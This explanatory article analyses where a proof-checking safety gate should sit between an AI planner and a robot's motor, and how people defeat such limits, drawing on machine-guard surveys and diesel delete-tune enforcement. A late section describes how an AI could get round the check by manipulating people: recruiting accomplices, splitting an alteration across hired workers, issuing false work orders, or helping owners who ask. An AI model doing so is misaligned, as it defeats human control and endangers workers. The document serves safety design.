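# Where to place a proof check between an AI planner and a motor, and how the check can be physically bypassed

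## How a command reaches a motor, and where a proof check can stand

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) would let a machine move only after a proof check, in which a small trusted program or circuit verifies a proof that the motion is safe. The AI that plans the motion has to supply this proof, called a certificate, which shows in machine-checkable form that a command satisfies a stated safety rule under stated assumptions. Engineers then have to trust the check but not the AI. This helps because a large neural network is very hard to verify directly.

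In a robot, the AI's command passes through planning software, controller firmware, a motor driver and a power stage before current flows in the motor's windings. These stages and the motor form the actuation chain. The proof check has to sit somewhere along this chain, and someone with the right access can reprogram, rewire or replace anything after it. A bypass is any way of making the motor move without an intact proof check having accepted the command. The check's position determines which facts it can use and how difficult it is to bypass.

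### From a plan to a torque

The elbow joint of a robot arm might have a brushless motor on a 48 V supply. The planner issues a command 10 times a second, the controller corrects the motion 1,000 times a second, and the power stage switches the supply into the motor's windings 20,000 times a second. Between commands, the controller runs 100 times and the power stage completes 2,000 switching cycles.

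Real robots have similar rates. *Helix*, a control model that the humanoid-robot company Figure announced in February 2025, runs a vision-language model at 7 to 9 Hz above a faster network at 200 Hz. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third layer at 1 kHz. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot on a 48 V supply whose motor drivers receive commands at 1 kHz and regulate current at 16 kHz.

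The planning software receives camera images, a task and the present positions of the joints. In the example, it is the only stage with data about the surroundings, such as the person standing at the bench or the knife in the gripper. It outputs a target, such as bending the elbow by 30 degrees over the next half second, which contains very little of this information. In Figure's first design, the slow model outputs a vector of numbers that the faster network has learned to interpret but that an engineer could not read as a target. A certificate about motion would therefore have to attach one layer further down, where joint targets first appear.

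Controller firmware runs on an embedded computer. It takes the target, reads the joint's angle and speed from a sensor, and uses a model of the arm's weight and geometry to compute, every millisecond, the torque that should bring the joint to the target. It can detect that the elbow is turning too fast, but it has no data on whether anyone is in the way. Engineers have traditionally written such programs by hand, but Figure replaced 109,504 lines of C++ with a 10-million-parameter neural network that turns joint states and body motion into actuator commands at 1 kHz. A check placed between an AI planner and such a controller has a learned component both above and below it.

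The motor driver converts the torque command into current. In a brushless motor, as *Physical AI* (2026) explains, electronics do the work of steering current from winding to winding as the rotor turns, and a technique called field-oriented control regulates the component of the current that produces torque. Writing i_q for that component, the torque at the joint is

τ = N · η · k_t · i_q

where N is the gear ratio, η the efficiency of the gearing and k_t the motor's torque constant. Suppose that N is 10, η is 0.9 and k_t is 0.1 newton-metres per ampere. A command for 9 newton-metres at the elbow is then a command for 10 amperes. The driver measures the actual current and turns the shortfall into a voltage. *Tripody* (2026), which presents a robot for construction work, gives the usual form of this inner loop:

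U_ref = K_P (I_ref − I) + K_I ∫ (I_ref − I) dt

Here I_ref is the driver's target current, I is the current it measures, and the two K's are fixed gains. No term represents the arm or the room. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), a study of legged robots with a 48 V drive, finds that such a loop behaves almost as a perfect torque source at low to moderate speeds. The motor delivers whatever torque the driver is commanded to produce, up to the limits of voltage and current, so anyone who can write to the driver's input controls the joint.

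The power stage comes last and is a group of transistors between the supply and the motor. To apply an average of 12 V to a winding, the transistors connect it to the 48 V supply for about a quarter of each 50-microsecond cycle, and the winding smooths the pulses into a steady current. Their input is a pattern of on and off signals. The motor has only wires, normally three, and any electronics that energise them correctly will turn it in the same way.

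Commands therefore carry less information about the task as they get closer to the motor. A torque of nine newton-metres can lift a box or press a hand against a table, and a check that receives only the torque command cannot distinguish the two. It can enforce a limit on torque, current or speed. Enforcing a rule about people requires data that exist only near the top, so a check lower down can do it only if someone builds a trustworthy way to send those data to it.

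The location of the drivers also matters. Morgan and colleagues put their robot's drivers in the torso to keep the arms light, and ran bundles of cable from there to the motors. *AGILOped* (2025), an open-source humanoid design, uses actuators that combine motor, gearbox and controller in one unit, so the connection between driver and motor is inside the housing.

### What the check does and what it takes on trust

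The scheme depends on a proof being quick and simple to check, even when finding it takes a great deal of search. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) applied the scheme to a one-tenth-scale model car. The car's main controller had to give a small monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and selected readings from a lidar (a laser range sensor). In the full design, the sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but not forge them. The monitor checked that every reading lay beyond the stopping distance, that the readings spanned the lane, and that no gap between them was wide enough to hide an obstacle above a set size.

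The team dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow. The controller left the flakes out of its certificate, but the remaining readings were dense enough for the monitor to let the car continue. Then the team altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded readings from thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor rejected the resulting certificate because it had a gap. The monitor needed 32 lines of code, against 2,162 for the controller with its libraries, and the team proved the monitor correct by hand. The trial was modest and the rule it enforced was crude. The software assumed the car was always at top speed, and the rule doesn't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The monitor's small size is the result that matters for placement, because a check of a few dozen lines could fit almost anywhere in the chain.

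For the elbow, a certificate might show that the forearm will stay below a certain speed for the next half second while a person is within reach. The proof would rely on assumptions about the person's reported position, the mass of the arm and how the controller responds to a target. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that certifies that a system meets its specification relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. If the model leaves out a second person in the room, the arm may hit that person even though the proof is valid.

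The trusted part of the system also includes the stages after the check. Jackson and colleagues removed perception and the main controller from the trusted part of their car, but sensors, low-level control and actuators stayed in it. Similarly, *Planning to Stop* (2026) certifies the motion plans of mobile robots, but its guarantee applies to a moving robot only if, among other things, the controller implements the contract that the certificate describes. If the firmware that was supposed to follow a trajectory is replaced, a proof about that trajectory no longer guarantees how the robot will move.

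In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) design a gate for software agents that make payments and bookings. No operation runs until a program called the Airlock accepts a proof that the operation keeps the agreed terms. They prove that the terms then hold even if the agent is malicious. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. The agent must also have no other channel to the things the contract protects, so the Airlock runs it in a sandbox. Sandboxing the agent is not enough to protect a motor, which can also be reached through a connector on a circuit board.

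None of this settles whether robots need such a gate. *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a 2026 literature review, argues that they need an independent layer to authorise actions before execution, but concedes that its case would weaken if low-level filters or a model's own confidence consistently prevented failures across different machines.

### Provable contracts

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extended the idea from software to physical machines in general. They define a provable contract as secure hardware that controls an action by checking that it complies with a formal specification before it takes place. The hardware might check a digital signature, a proof attached to a program, or a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing the data behind it. Their examples include drones, robots, DNA synthesisers and the processors that run AI.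 The checking program can be tiny. They cite a verifier for the Metamath proof system that takes 300 lines of Python and can check proofs in all of mainstream mathematics.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that legal contracts work through fear of a court, whereas a machine under a provable contract complies because violation is "provably physically impossible". A proof about a command cannot guarantee this on its own, because somebody could solder in a wire that bypasses the checking hardware. They treat the proof-checking hardware as the core of the system's security, call tamper detection critical to it, and grant that an adversary who spends enough energy can probably destroy any device. They propose sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure, acceleration and the like, which would trigger zeroisation, the erasure of the device's secret keys. They also consider fuses that would permanently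 disable the machine, but note that an attacker who only wants to stop it could trigger them deliberately.

Omohundro later added that tamper sensing has to be part of the device's core operation, and that robots need the same technology. This matters for a motor because erasing a key stops only components that need the key to work, and an ordinary power stage does not need one. A tamper sensor on a circuit board beside the chain could detect an intruder and erase everything the board holds while the elbow kept turning. Whether anyone can prove that a set of sensors catches every physical attack is in dispute. The definition of a provable contract also does not specify at which stage of the chain the secure hardware should stand.

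### Three demands on a reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for such mechanisms for half a century. The US Air Force asked a panel how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel's report, centers on the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must always be invoked, be tamperproof, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

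Anderson explained that if the first demand fails and the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. The panel's example was the Honeywell operating system GCOS III. Hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this confinement did not apply when the operating system acted on a program's behalf. Users therefore had to trust the 200,000 to 300,000 instructions of the system and its supporting software, which were too many for anyone to verify.

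If the proof check is in the planning software, the controller firmware is in the same position as GCOS III. The firmware follows any target it receives, whether from the planner or from a laptop on the service port, but only the planner's targets have been checked. Putting the check in the firmware covers the laptop's targets too, but not torque commands that enter at the driver. Each step closer to the motor removes one more way to bypass the check, so whether the check is "always invoked" depends first on where it is placed.

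But a check closer to the motor has less time to run. It has up to 100 milliseconds for each plan, one millisecond for each torque command and 50 microseconds for each switching cycle. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) proposes a small verified checker, in a protected area of the processor, that validates every command to the actuators even after an attacker has taken over the control software. On the small rover in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023), switching into the protected area took so long that the control task could meet its 200-millisecond deadline only by checking two of its four commands, chosen at random. The paper describes the loss of security as minor, but a dangerous command would have a 50% chance of going through unchecked, and one such command may be enough to hurt someone.

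*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) applied the second demand to alteration by hand as well as by program. The panel did not have to solve the manual part because it assumed that the computer had adequate physical protection. A robot in its owner's workshop lacks that protection, so who can reach the check depends on where it is placed. If the check is a program on a networked planning computer, anyone who breaks into that computer can reach it. Reaching a circuit inside the forearm takes only a screwdriver and an hour alone with the arm.

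No device outside a guarded room is completely tamperproof, so engineers work with three weaker properties. Tamper resistance makes interference hard, for example by embedding a circuit in resin. Tamper evidence, such as a broken seal, shows that interference has happened. It protects the device only if somebody inspects the seal and acts on what they find. Tamper response makes the device react to interference, usually by erasing its secret keys and other sensitive data (zeroisation).

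The third demand, that the check be small, depends more on the safety rule than on where the check sits. A rule about people takes more code than a limit on current, which takes only a few lines anywhere.

### The cheapest bypass

Number the stages from 1, the planning software, to 5, the motor, and suppose that the check stands at stage k. An adversary who wants the elbow to move without an accepted certificate has two kinds of option. One is to disable the check where it stands, by altering it, disconnecting it or feeding it false data. Call the cost of this D_k. The other is to leave the check alone and drive the machine from some later stage j onward with unchecked equipment, at a cost of S_j. Replacing the stage that holds the check falls under this second heading, since the replacement then feeds the next stage. An adversary who knows the options will take the cheapest, so the cost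 of a bypass is

C_k = min(D_k, S_(k+1), …, S_motor)

Under the cheapest-bypass rule, a placement is only as strong as the easiest way to disable the check or to drive the motor from a point beyond it. In an example with invented figures, disabling the check takes 20 arbitrary units of effort at any stage. Sending the controller a target from another computer takes 1, sending the driver a torque command takes 3, feeding switching signals to the power stage takes 9, and connecting a complete foreign drive to the motor's wires takes 6. The last figure is lower than the one before it because three motor wires may well be easier to reach than the inputs of the individual transistors.

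| Check stands in | Terms in the minimum | Cost of a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | D_1, S_2, S_3, S_4, S_motor | 1 |
| Controller firmware | D_2, S_3, S_4, S_motor | 3 |
| Motor driver | D_3, S_4, S_motor | 6 |
| Power stage | D_4, S_motor | 6 |

Moving the check down the chain removes terms from the minimum, which raises the bypass cost whenever the smallest term is removed. Moving it from the driver to the power stage doesn't remove the smallest term, so the cost stays the same. Hardening the check to a D of 200 would also leave the result in every row unchanged. Moving the check can even lower the bypass cost, because it replaces one D with another. If the check in the driver cost only 2 to disable, bypassing it would cost less than bypassing the check in the firmware. In general, moving the check from stage k to the next stage lowers the bypass cost exactly when D_(k+1)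 is smaller than C_k.

The minimum always includes S_motor, because somebody can replace the last parts of the chain wherever the check stands. C_k therefore cannot exceed S_motor. The market for parts keeps S_motor low for ordinary motors. *AGILOped* lists its complete actuators at 545 US dollars each, and *Design and Characterization of a Unified Continuum Robot Actuation Platform* (2026) uses a commercial board that drives two different types of motor on any supply from 12 to 57.6 V. To raise this limit, a designer would have to make the motor itself useless without the check.

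The difficulty and expense of a bypass also depend on who attempts it, and four kinds of adversary need separate treatment. A remote software attacker reaches the machine only through a network and can change its programs but not its wiring. An owner has the machine at home or at work, with unlimited time, no witnesses and the right to buy parts for it. A technician has skill, tools and service passwords, but usually only for the length of a visit. An AI directing people cannot do the physical work itself, so it gets others to do it, and Tegmark and Omohundro list persuasion, bribery or blackmail as the means.

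A remote attacker cannot carry out any step that requires touching the machine, so a check in the driver may be very strong against such an attacker even if a hobbyist could remove it in an afternoon. The AI, however, could get an owner or a technician to carry out those steps, which can be very easy if the person does not know what the alteration is for.

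## What owners and technicians have done to built-in limits

Robots with a proof check are not yet in ordinary workshops, so evidence on how owners and technicians would treat the check has to come from existing limits on other machines. Machine guards, emission controls on diesel trucks and speed limits on electric bicycles all restrict a machine to protect people, and anyone with the right tools can reach them. The records for guards and trucks are good enough to show roughly how often people remove such limits and why.

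### Machine guards

Presses and lathes have guards that keep hands away from moving parts. If a guard can open, a switch normally stops the machine when it does. Safety engineers say someone has defeated a guard when they remove it or make the switch register it as closed while it is open.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a survey that the German accident insurers, whose umbrella body is the DGUV, ran from 2020 to 2022. It had 16 questions and took less than five minutes. The organisers handed it out at trade fairs and seminars and advertised it in journals and on social media, and 839 people replied. The survey did not include a count of machines. Just under 70% of respondents were safety professionals, who gave estimates for the companies they worked in or supervised.

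On average, the respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily (for the length of a task) and 10% permanently. Their estimates varied widely. The average could be too high, because people who answer an advertisement about defeated guards may have seen more of them than most, or too low, because operators hide defeated guards from safety staff.

An earlier German study, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), evaluated 940 questionnaires from inspectors and safety experts, who estimated that 14% of protective devices in metalworking companies were permanently defeated and 23% temporarily. The total of about 37% cannot be compared directly with the later, lower figure, because it is a share of devices rather than machines and covers only metalworking companies. For example, if a workshop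 has ten machines with four guards each, and operators defeat one guard on each of three machines, 30% of the machines have a defeated guard but only 7.5% of the guards are defeated.

If every machine has the same number of protective devices, the share of machines with at least one defeated device is at least as high as the share of devices defeated. A figure of 37% of devices would then mean at least 37% of metalworking machines. The later survey estimated that 39.6% of machines in wood and metal companies were affected. Together, the studies are poor evidence of any decline, although 57.3% of the later survey's respondents believed that defeating had become rarer over the previous ten years.

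It is clearer why people defeat safeguards than how often they do. When respondents to the later survey were asked which tasks most often lead people to defeat a safeguard, 63.3% named troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52.1% setting up and adjusting, and 51.1% repair. These tasks require someone to watch the machine move from close by, often with the guard open, and many machines have no safe operating mode for that. Responses to the 2006 questionnaire were similar, with 423 mentions of troubleshooting and 143 of automatic operation.

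The same project also analysed about 200 machines in detail with the help of operators, according to *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* by Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006). Some had special operating modes that nobody could use without defeating a guard. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) reports that half of the defeated machines carried the CE mark, by which a maker declares that a product meets European rules. That paper also cites a review that collected 72 possible incentives to bypass a safeguard, grouped under ergonomics, productivity, the machine and its safeguards, behaviour, and corporate climate.

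People seem much more likely to defeat a safeguard that gets in their way. In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents reported that people defeated movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone breaks a beam. DGUV attributes the lower figure to workers finding these devices less of a hindrance. They may also be harder to defeat, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* nevertheless puts most defeating down to shortcomings in the machine's safety concept, and regards a machine with a high incentive for defeating as unsafe.

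Just over half of the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the defeated safeguard, and only 16.9% could rule it out. Where superiors tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, against 22.9% elsewhere, and that 10.9% had permanently defeated safeguards, against 5.7%. The same person supplied both answers, so someone who notices more defeated guards will also know of more managers who looked away. Tolerance probably does encourage defeating, but these percentages are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The estimated share of machines affected was also higher in small firms (37.1%) than in large ones (23.1%), which matters for a robot in a ten-person workshop.

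Manufacturers' staff defeat safeguards too. In the later survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen them do it, mostly during installation, test runs and first commissioning. Several reported that the fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with substitute parts for bypassing the switches. This is evidence against assuming, when judging where to place a proof check, that the manufacturer's technicians will protect it.

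### Diesel trucks and the trade in tunes

An operator who bypasses a machine guard takes on part of the risk, because guards mostly protect the people who work at the machine. A diesel truck's emission controls protect everyone who breathes the air behind it, but the owner pays for their upkeep. Software in the engine's control unit manages the filters, catalysts and exhaust recirculation, and a diagnostic system turns on a warning light when they fail. Removing the hardware almost always requires changing the software, so sellers offer "delete tunes", files that reprogram the engine to run without its emission controls and keep the warning light off.

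The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) used sales of such tunes to count altered trucks. The sales records came from civil enforcement cases covering 2009 to 2019. Investigators counted each sale as one truck, because a tune normally works on only one vehicle at a time and the buyer has to give that vehicle's identification number to unlock the tune. They counted 557,478 large pickups with their emission controls completely removed or disabled, about 15% of the trucks of that class built with those controls.

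Sales records confirmed 352,109 of these, or about 9%. The investigators estimated the rest by assuming that a distributor's records captured a quarter, half or three quarters of a product's sales. They left out 12 product lines for which they had no data and every truck that had a tune but kept its hardware. EPA says the report is not an estimate of national prevalence, but it is reasonable to read it as evidence that about one truck in ten, and quite possibly more, lost its controls.

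Owners had their trucks altered to avoid the cost and time of maintaining the controls, to gain power or fuel economy, or to customise the truck. EPA does not say how common each motive was, but the ages of the trucks give some indication. About half were no more than three years old when they were altered, and over 85% were no more than eight. These ages are rough, since the investigators inferred them from sales dates and model years. Many of the trucks were still too new for worn-out parts to be the whole explanation, so a good number of owners must have wanted more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck.

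Few of these owners could have written a tune themselves, but they could buy one. The investigators found 32 makers of delete tunes with 57 product lines. Other firms made the pipes and plates that replace the removed hardware, and online dealers and repair shops sold and installed everything. According to court documents summarised by EPA, the owner of PPEI, a tuning company, said it had tuned over 175,000 vehicles, at a rate of more than 500 a week. A single technician could reach customers across the country. FreightWaves' *Conspiracy to disable truck emission controls nets guilty plea* describes a man in New Jersey who advertised on social media and removed the emission control software from hundreds of trucks.

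Guillén (2026), in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*, lists nine convicted men whose businesses varied widely in scale. One man had altered at least 13 trucks belonging to his own logistics company, while another had helped sell or install more than 250,000 devices. The second man and his company faced $10 million in fines and civil penalties. One of the company's product lines, imitations of another firm's tuners, had brought in about $33 million.

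Federal investigators concentrated on makers and sellers rather than owners, and enforcement weakened considerably in 2026. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reported that in January the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop criminal cases over these devices, on the theory that the law allows only civil action against tampering with the diagnostic software. Career lawyers at the EPA disagreed, but the agency also stopped its criminal investigations. In March a court ended the probation of the company that had sold the imitation tuners and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to the company's law firm, Sidley (2026). The nine pardons followed in July.

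Civil penalties remain, and Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won't pursue jail time for diesel deleting* (2026) puts them at $45,268 for each tampered engine. A designer who counts on the law to deter bypass should consider that a government can withdraw much of that deterrent within a year, while the machines already sold stay in use for decades.

Manufacturers can defeat limits too, and hardening a device against its owner doesn't stop them, because they write the firmware. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 over software it had built into its cars to cheat emissions tests, and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

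There is a similar trade for electric bicycles, which have a much smaller actuation chain. In the European Union a pedal-assisted bicycle counts legally as a bicycle only if its motor stops helping at 25 km/h. The drive unit calculates the speed from a sensor at the wheel. Tuning kits falsify that signal so that the motor keeps assisting above the limit, and the rider does not have to modify the controller, driver or motor. Bosch, a large maker of drive units, responded around 2020 with software in the unit that looks for implausible speed signals and cuts the assistance when it finds them. After repeated detections a dealer has to reset the unit. The software made the old kits useless, but sellers had to find a way around it only once, and they then brought out new versions advertised as undetectable.

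### When one solution serves many owners

The cost of disabling a check, D_k in the cheapest-bypass rule, is easy to misjudge if one imagines a lone owner at a bench. Let F be the cost of working out a bypass, n the number of owners who share it, and v the cost of applying it to one more machine. The cost for each owner is then

D_k = F/n + v

plus whatever profit the seller can take. Take the elbow's check in the motor driver, where the cheapest bypass was a foreign drive at 6. Suppose that working out how to disable the check costs 200, that 100 owners share the method, and that applying it costs 1. Each owner pays 3. Disabling the check has become the cheapest bypass, and the placement is worth half of what it seemed to be. With more than 40 owners, the shared method already costs less than the foreign drive.

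If 100 owners share a method, making it ten times harder to find, with F rising from 20 to 200, increases the work per owner only two and a half times, from 1.2 to 3. A designer gets more from raising v, the work that must be repeated on each machine. If all robots of a model share the same firmware and the same secret, v may be little more than the time needed to load a file. Giving each machine its own secret raises v because somebody then has to do most of the work again on every one.

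A method of defeating engine controls that is too expensive for any one truck owner can be worth buying for a seller who can reuse it. According to the Justice Department's *North Carolina auto parts seller and its owner pay 10m*, Rudy's Performance Parts first paid a software technician to convert tuners, then bought a laptop with the conversion software for 850,000 dollars. It sold about 43,900 imitation tuners in all, at an average of roughly 750 dollars. Some of them predate the laptop, but even if the laptop had produced only a tenth of the total, it would have added less than 200 dollars to the cost of each tuner it produced.

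A market for bypasses needs many similar machines. A truck tune often fits only trucks with the same make, engine and emission controls, but these groups are large. A specialised robot that sells 50 units a year might not attract a seller. But if its maker buys a standard controller or motor driver that a hundred other products use, the potential market depends on how many of those boards exist worldwide.

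### A check that refuses useful commands

A proof check will sometimes refuse a harmless motion because the planner could not find a proof or because the assumptions were too cautious. The closest parallel is the derate in recent diesel engines. These engines spray a fluid into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. When the fluid runs out or the system detects a fault, the software cuts the engine's power or the vehicle's speed. A faulty sensor can therefore slow a truck that meets emissions limits.

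In response to operators' complaints, EPA asked manufacturers in August 2025 to soften the derates. In March 2026, it told them they could stop inaccurate fault reports by replacing one type of sensor with another. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) would remove derates from new engines and alert drivers with a light or a sound instead. EPA (2026) argues that sudden losses of speed endanger safety as well as productivity. The rule was still not final in mid-November, according to Clark (2026) in *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*.

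Eight environmental groups oppose the change. Their joint submission, NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), calls the derate the primary means of ensuring compliance and predicts that removing it will encourage tampering. The claim about compliance seems right, since an owner who can drive on without the fluid has little reason to buy any. The prediction about tampering is less certain, because such an owner also has less reason to pay for a delete tune. Removing the derate might therefore reduce the number of altered trucks while increasing pollution. Similarly, if a proof check only warned the operator, hardly anyone would bother to bypass it, but the arm would move without an accepted certificate whenever the operator ignored the warning.

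Suppose, then, that the check keeps its power to refuse. An owner stands to gain from a bypass when

B + H > p + E

where B is the value of whatever the safety rule forbids, such as faster motion, H the cost of mistaken refusals, p the price of the bypass and E the expected cost of penalties and accidents as the owner sees it. That last qualification matters, because Lüken and colleagues found that operators rated the added danger of a defeated guard well below the inspectors' estimates.

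H can be large even when the check is rarely wrong. The planner in the elbow example issues 10 commands a second, or 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If the check wrongly refuses one in 10,000, there will be about 29 mistaken refusals a shift. If each takes up half a minute of a worker's time, at 30 dollars an hour, the owner loses 60 hours, or 1,800 dollars, over 250 shifts. A bypass at the price of an imitation tuner would then pay for itself in five months. At one mistaken refusal in a million, the yearly loss falls to 18 dollars, and mistaken refusals alone would no longer give anyone a reason to buy a bypass.

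These figures are invented, except for the price of the tuner, and they are pessimistic in one respect, since a planner whose command fails can try another. If the second command passes a tenth of a second later, nobody at the bench will notice. The owner loses money when there is no acceptable alternative, because the arm stops and somebody has to sort out the problem.

Such refusals are likely to cluster during setup, fault clearing and repair. A technician who has removed a cover, fitted a heavier gripper or put a hand near the joint to feel for a fault has invalidated some of the assumptions behind the elbow's certificates, so a sound check should refuse. According to the German surveys, workers already defeat guards during these tasks. A low average rate of refusals would not protect the check if most of them affected technicians, who have the tools and the service password to bypass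 it.

In machine safety, the remedy is to provide a safe operating mode for these jobs. For the elbow, it might be a separate rule that allows only slow motion at low torque while the technician holds down a button. A proof for that rule would need few assumptions about the surroundings. But the rule has to set lower speed and force limits than the one it replaces. If the maintenance mode allowed the arm to move at full speed beside a person, switching to it would be the easiest bypass, and many owners would leave it on permanently, as some already leave guards bypassed.

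The parallels are looser in other respects. A delete tune gives the owner more power on every journey, whereas a proof check has no effect on the robot while it accepts commands, so B may be close to zero for a contented owner. B will be higher for an owner who is paid by the piece and whose robot slows down whenever someone walks past. The rates also can't be used as forecasts. The figure of a tenth of machines with permanently defeated guards comes from the impressions of safety staff, while the figure of roughly a tenth of pickups without emission controls comes from the sales records of firms under investigation. They do justify planning for owners to bypass the check routinely, perhaps on one machine in ten, rather than treating bypass as the work of a rare and determined attacker.

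These cases also differ in who is in danger. An operator who reaches past an open guard risks their own hand, so they have some reason to be careful. The truck owner harms strangers they will probably never meet. A robot in a shared workshop falls between the two, because the owner who buys the bypass to raise output is often not the person working at the bench.

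## When an AI gets people to alter the machine

If the proof check rejects an AI planner's commands and the planner cannot reach the check over a network, it can alter a wire or connector only by getting a person to do it. The AI might direct that person to pursue a goal that the check blocks, to follow a human operator's instructions, or to help an owner who asked. Which safeguard has to fail for the bypass to succeed depends mostly on what the person knows.

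### Four kinds of helper

Suppose that the elbow's check stands in the motor driver, and that the cheapest bypass is to connect a foreign drive to the motor.

A willing accomplice knows what the foreign drive is for and installs it anyway, for money, out of conviction or under threat. The employer's trust in people with access fails as a safeguard here, because the accomplice already has the keys and a reason to be near the robot.

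A paid worker may know only one step of the alteration. One worker could deliver a parcel, another photograph a cabinet, and a third replace a part listed as faulty in the job description. Because each task looks harmless, neither the workers' judgement nor a marketplace that screens tasks one at a time offers protection.

A technician following a false work order understands the alteration but believes the manufacturer or employer approved it. The technician may be honest and competent, but the procedure is weak because it lets technicians follow work orders without verifying them.

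An AI doesn't have to deceive an owner who already wants to remove the limit, usually to save money or time. The owner simply asks an AI how to do it. If the AI helps, the model's own restrictions have failed, and the owner's lack of skill no longer makes the bypass expensive. This can happen even if the AI has no goals of its own.

### Hiring people through a software interface

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for workers, post tasks and manage payments through a programming interface. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Ninety-nine of them (32.7%) came through programming interfaces, and the median price was 25 dollars per worker. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation but does not rule out a person behind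 it.

Only 14 of the 303 tasks required the worker to be in a particular place. One task was to deliver an item to a named place in Barcelona at an exact time. Another was to design a robot's outer shell, with camera holes and screw positions, for 90 dollars.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings from 31 May, almost all of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5% included action in the physical world. That is far above the February share of on-site tasks, probably because it includes physical tasks that a worker can do anywhere. The share was 75.0% among the 72 listings whose requester carried an agent or bot label, against 44.7% for requesters labelled human. The labels are unverified and the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, so the difference may mean little. For a robot, the more relevant figure is that 37.1% of all the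 listings called for a photograph as proof, since a photograph would let a requester who cannot visit the workshop check that a part is in place.

Workers cannot tell who is hiring them. In the February data, 300 of the 303 tasks were labeled as coming from a human, including all 99 that came through programming interfaces.

The market is still small. Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting totals for the places that requesters filled, but even the higher one is under 3% of the 12,049 on offer. YeckehZaare found two rival marketplaces nearly empty. For now, these services look more useful for finding couriers and photographers than for finding someone who can open a robot's forearm, and a stranger hired for 25 dollars would also have to get into the workshop.

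Screening would catch crude abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules on their 303 tasks and flagged 52, only one of them wrongly. But the rules check for signs such as requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another service, so a request to replace a faulty circuit board would pass. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that filters must assess combinations of harmless-looking steps. Even such a filter would miss the combination if the requester placed each step on a different marketplace. The paper also lists liability for an agent's dangerous instructions as an open question.

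### How far models can persuade

Researchers cannot ethically test whether a model can talk someone into disabling a safety device, so they measure less dangerous acts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. By analogy, a model would have most success with technicians who already find the check a nuisance, and the German surveys of machine guards suggest that such technicians are common.

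Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human experts across 18,978 conversations. In one experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Such fading matters less for a bypass, because it stays in place even if the person who fitted it later changes their mind.

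In the same project's experiments on political attitudes, participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied. A technician may therefore have trouble spotting a false work order. But when the researchers limited the model to the message length and writing speed of human debaters, it lost its advantage over coached debaters. Work orders are short, so a model may write a false one no more convincingly than a practised fraudster would.

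Findings about AI manipulation in one setting may not apply in a workshop. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested a Google model on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but its manipulation differed between public policy, finance and health, and between countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so an employer who scanned technicians' chats for such tactics could miss the conversations in which manipulation succeeded.

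All these experiments asked paid volunteers to do things with little at stake. A technician who removes a safety check risks losing their job and perhaps injuring a colleague. The experiments make it likely that a model would sometimes get someone to do it, but they give no usable estimate of how often.

### How much help a novice gets

The person also has to be able to do the work. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use the company's AI model, Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks and the other completed six, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

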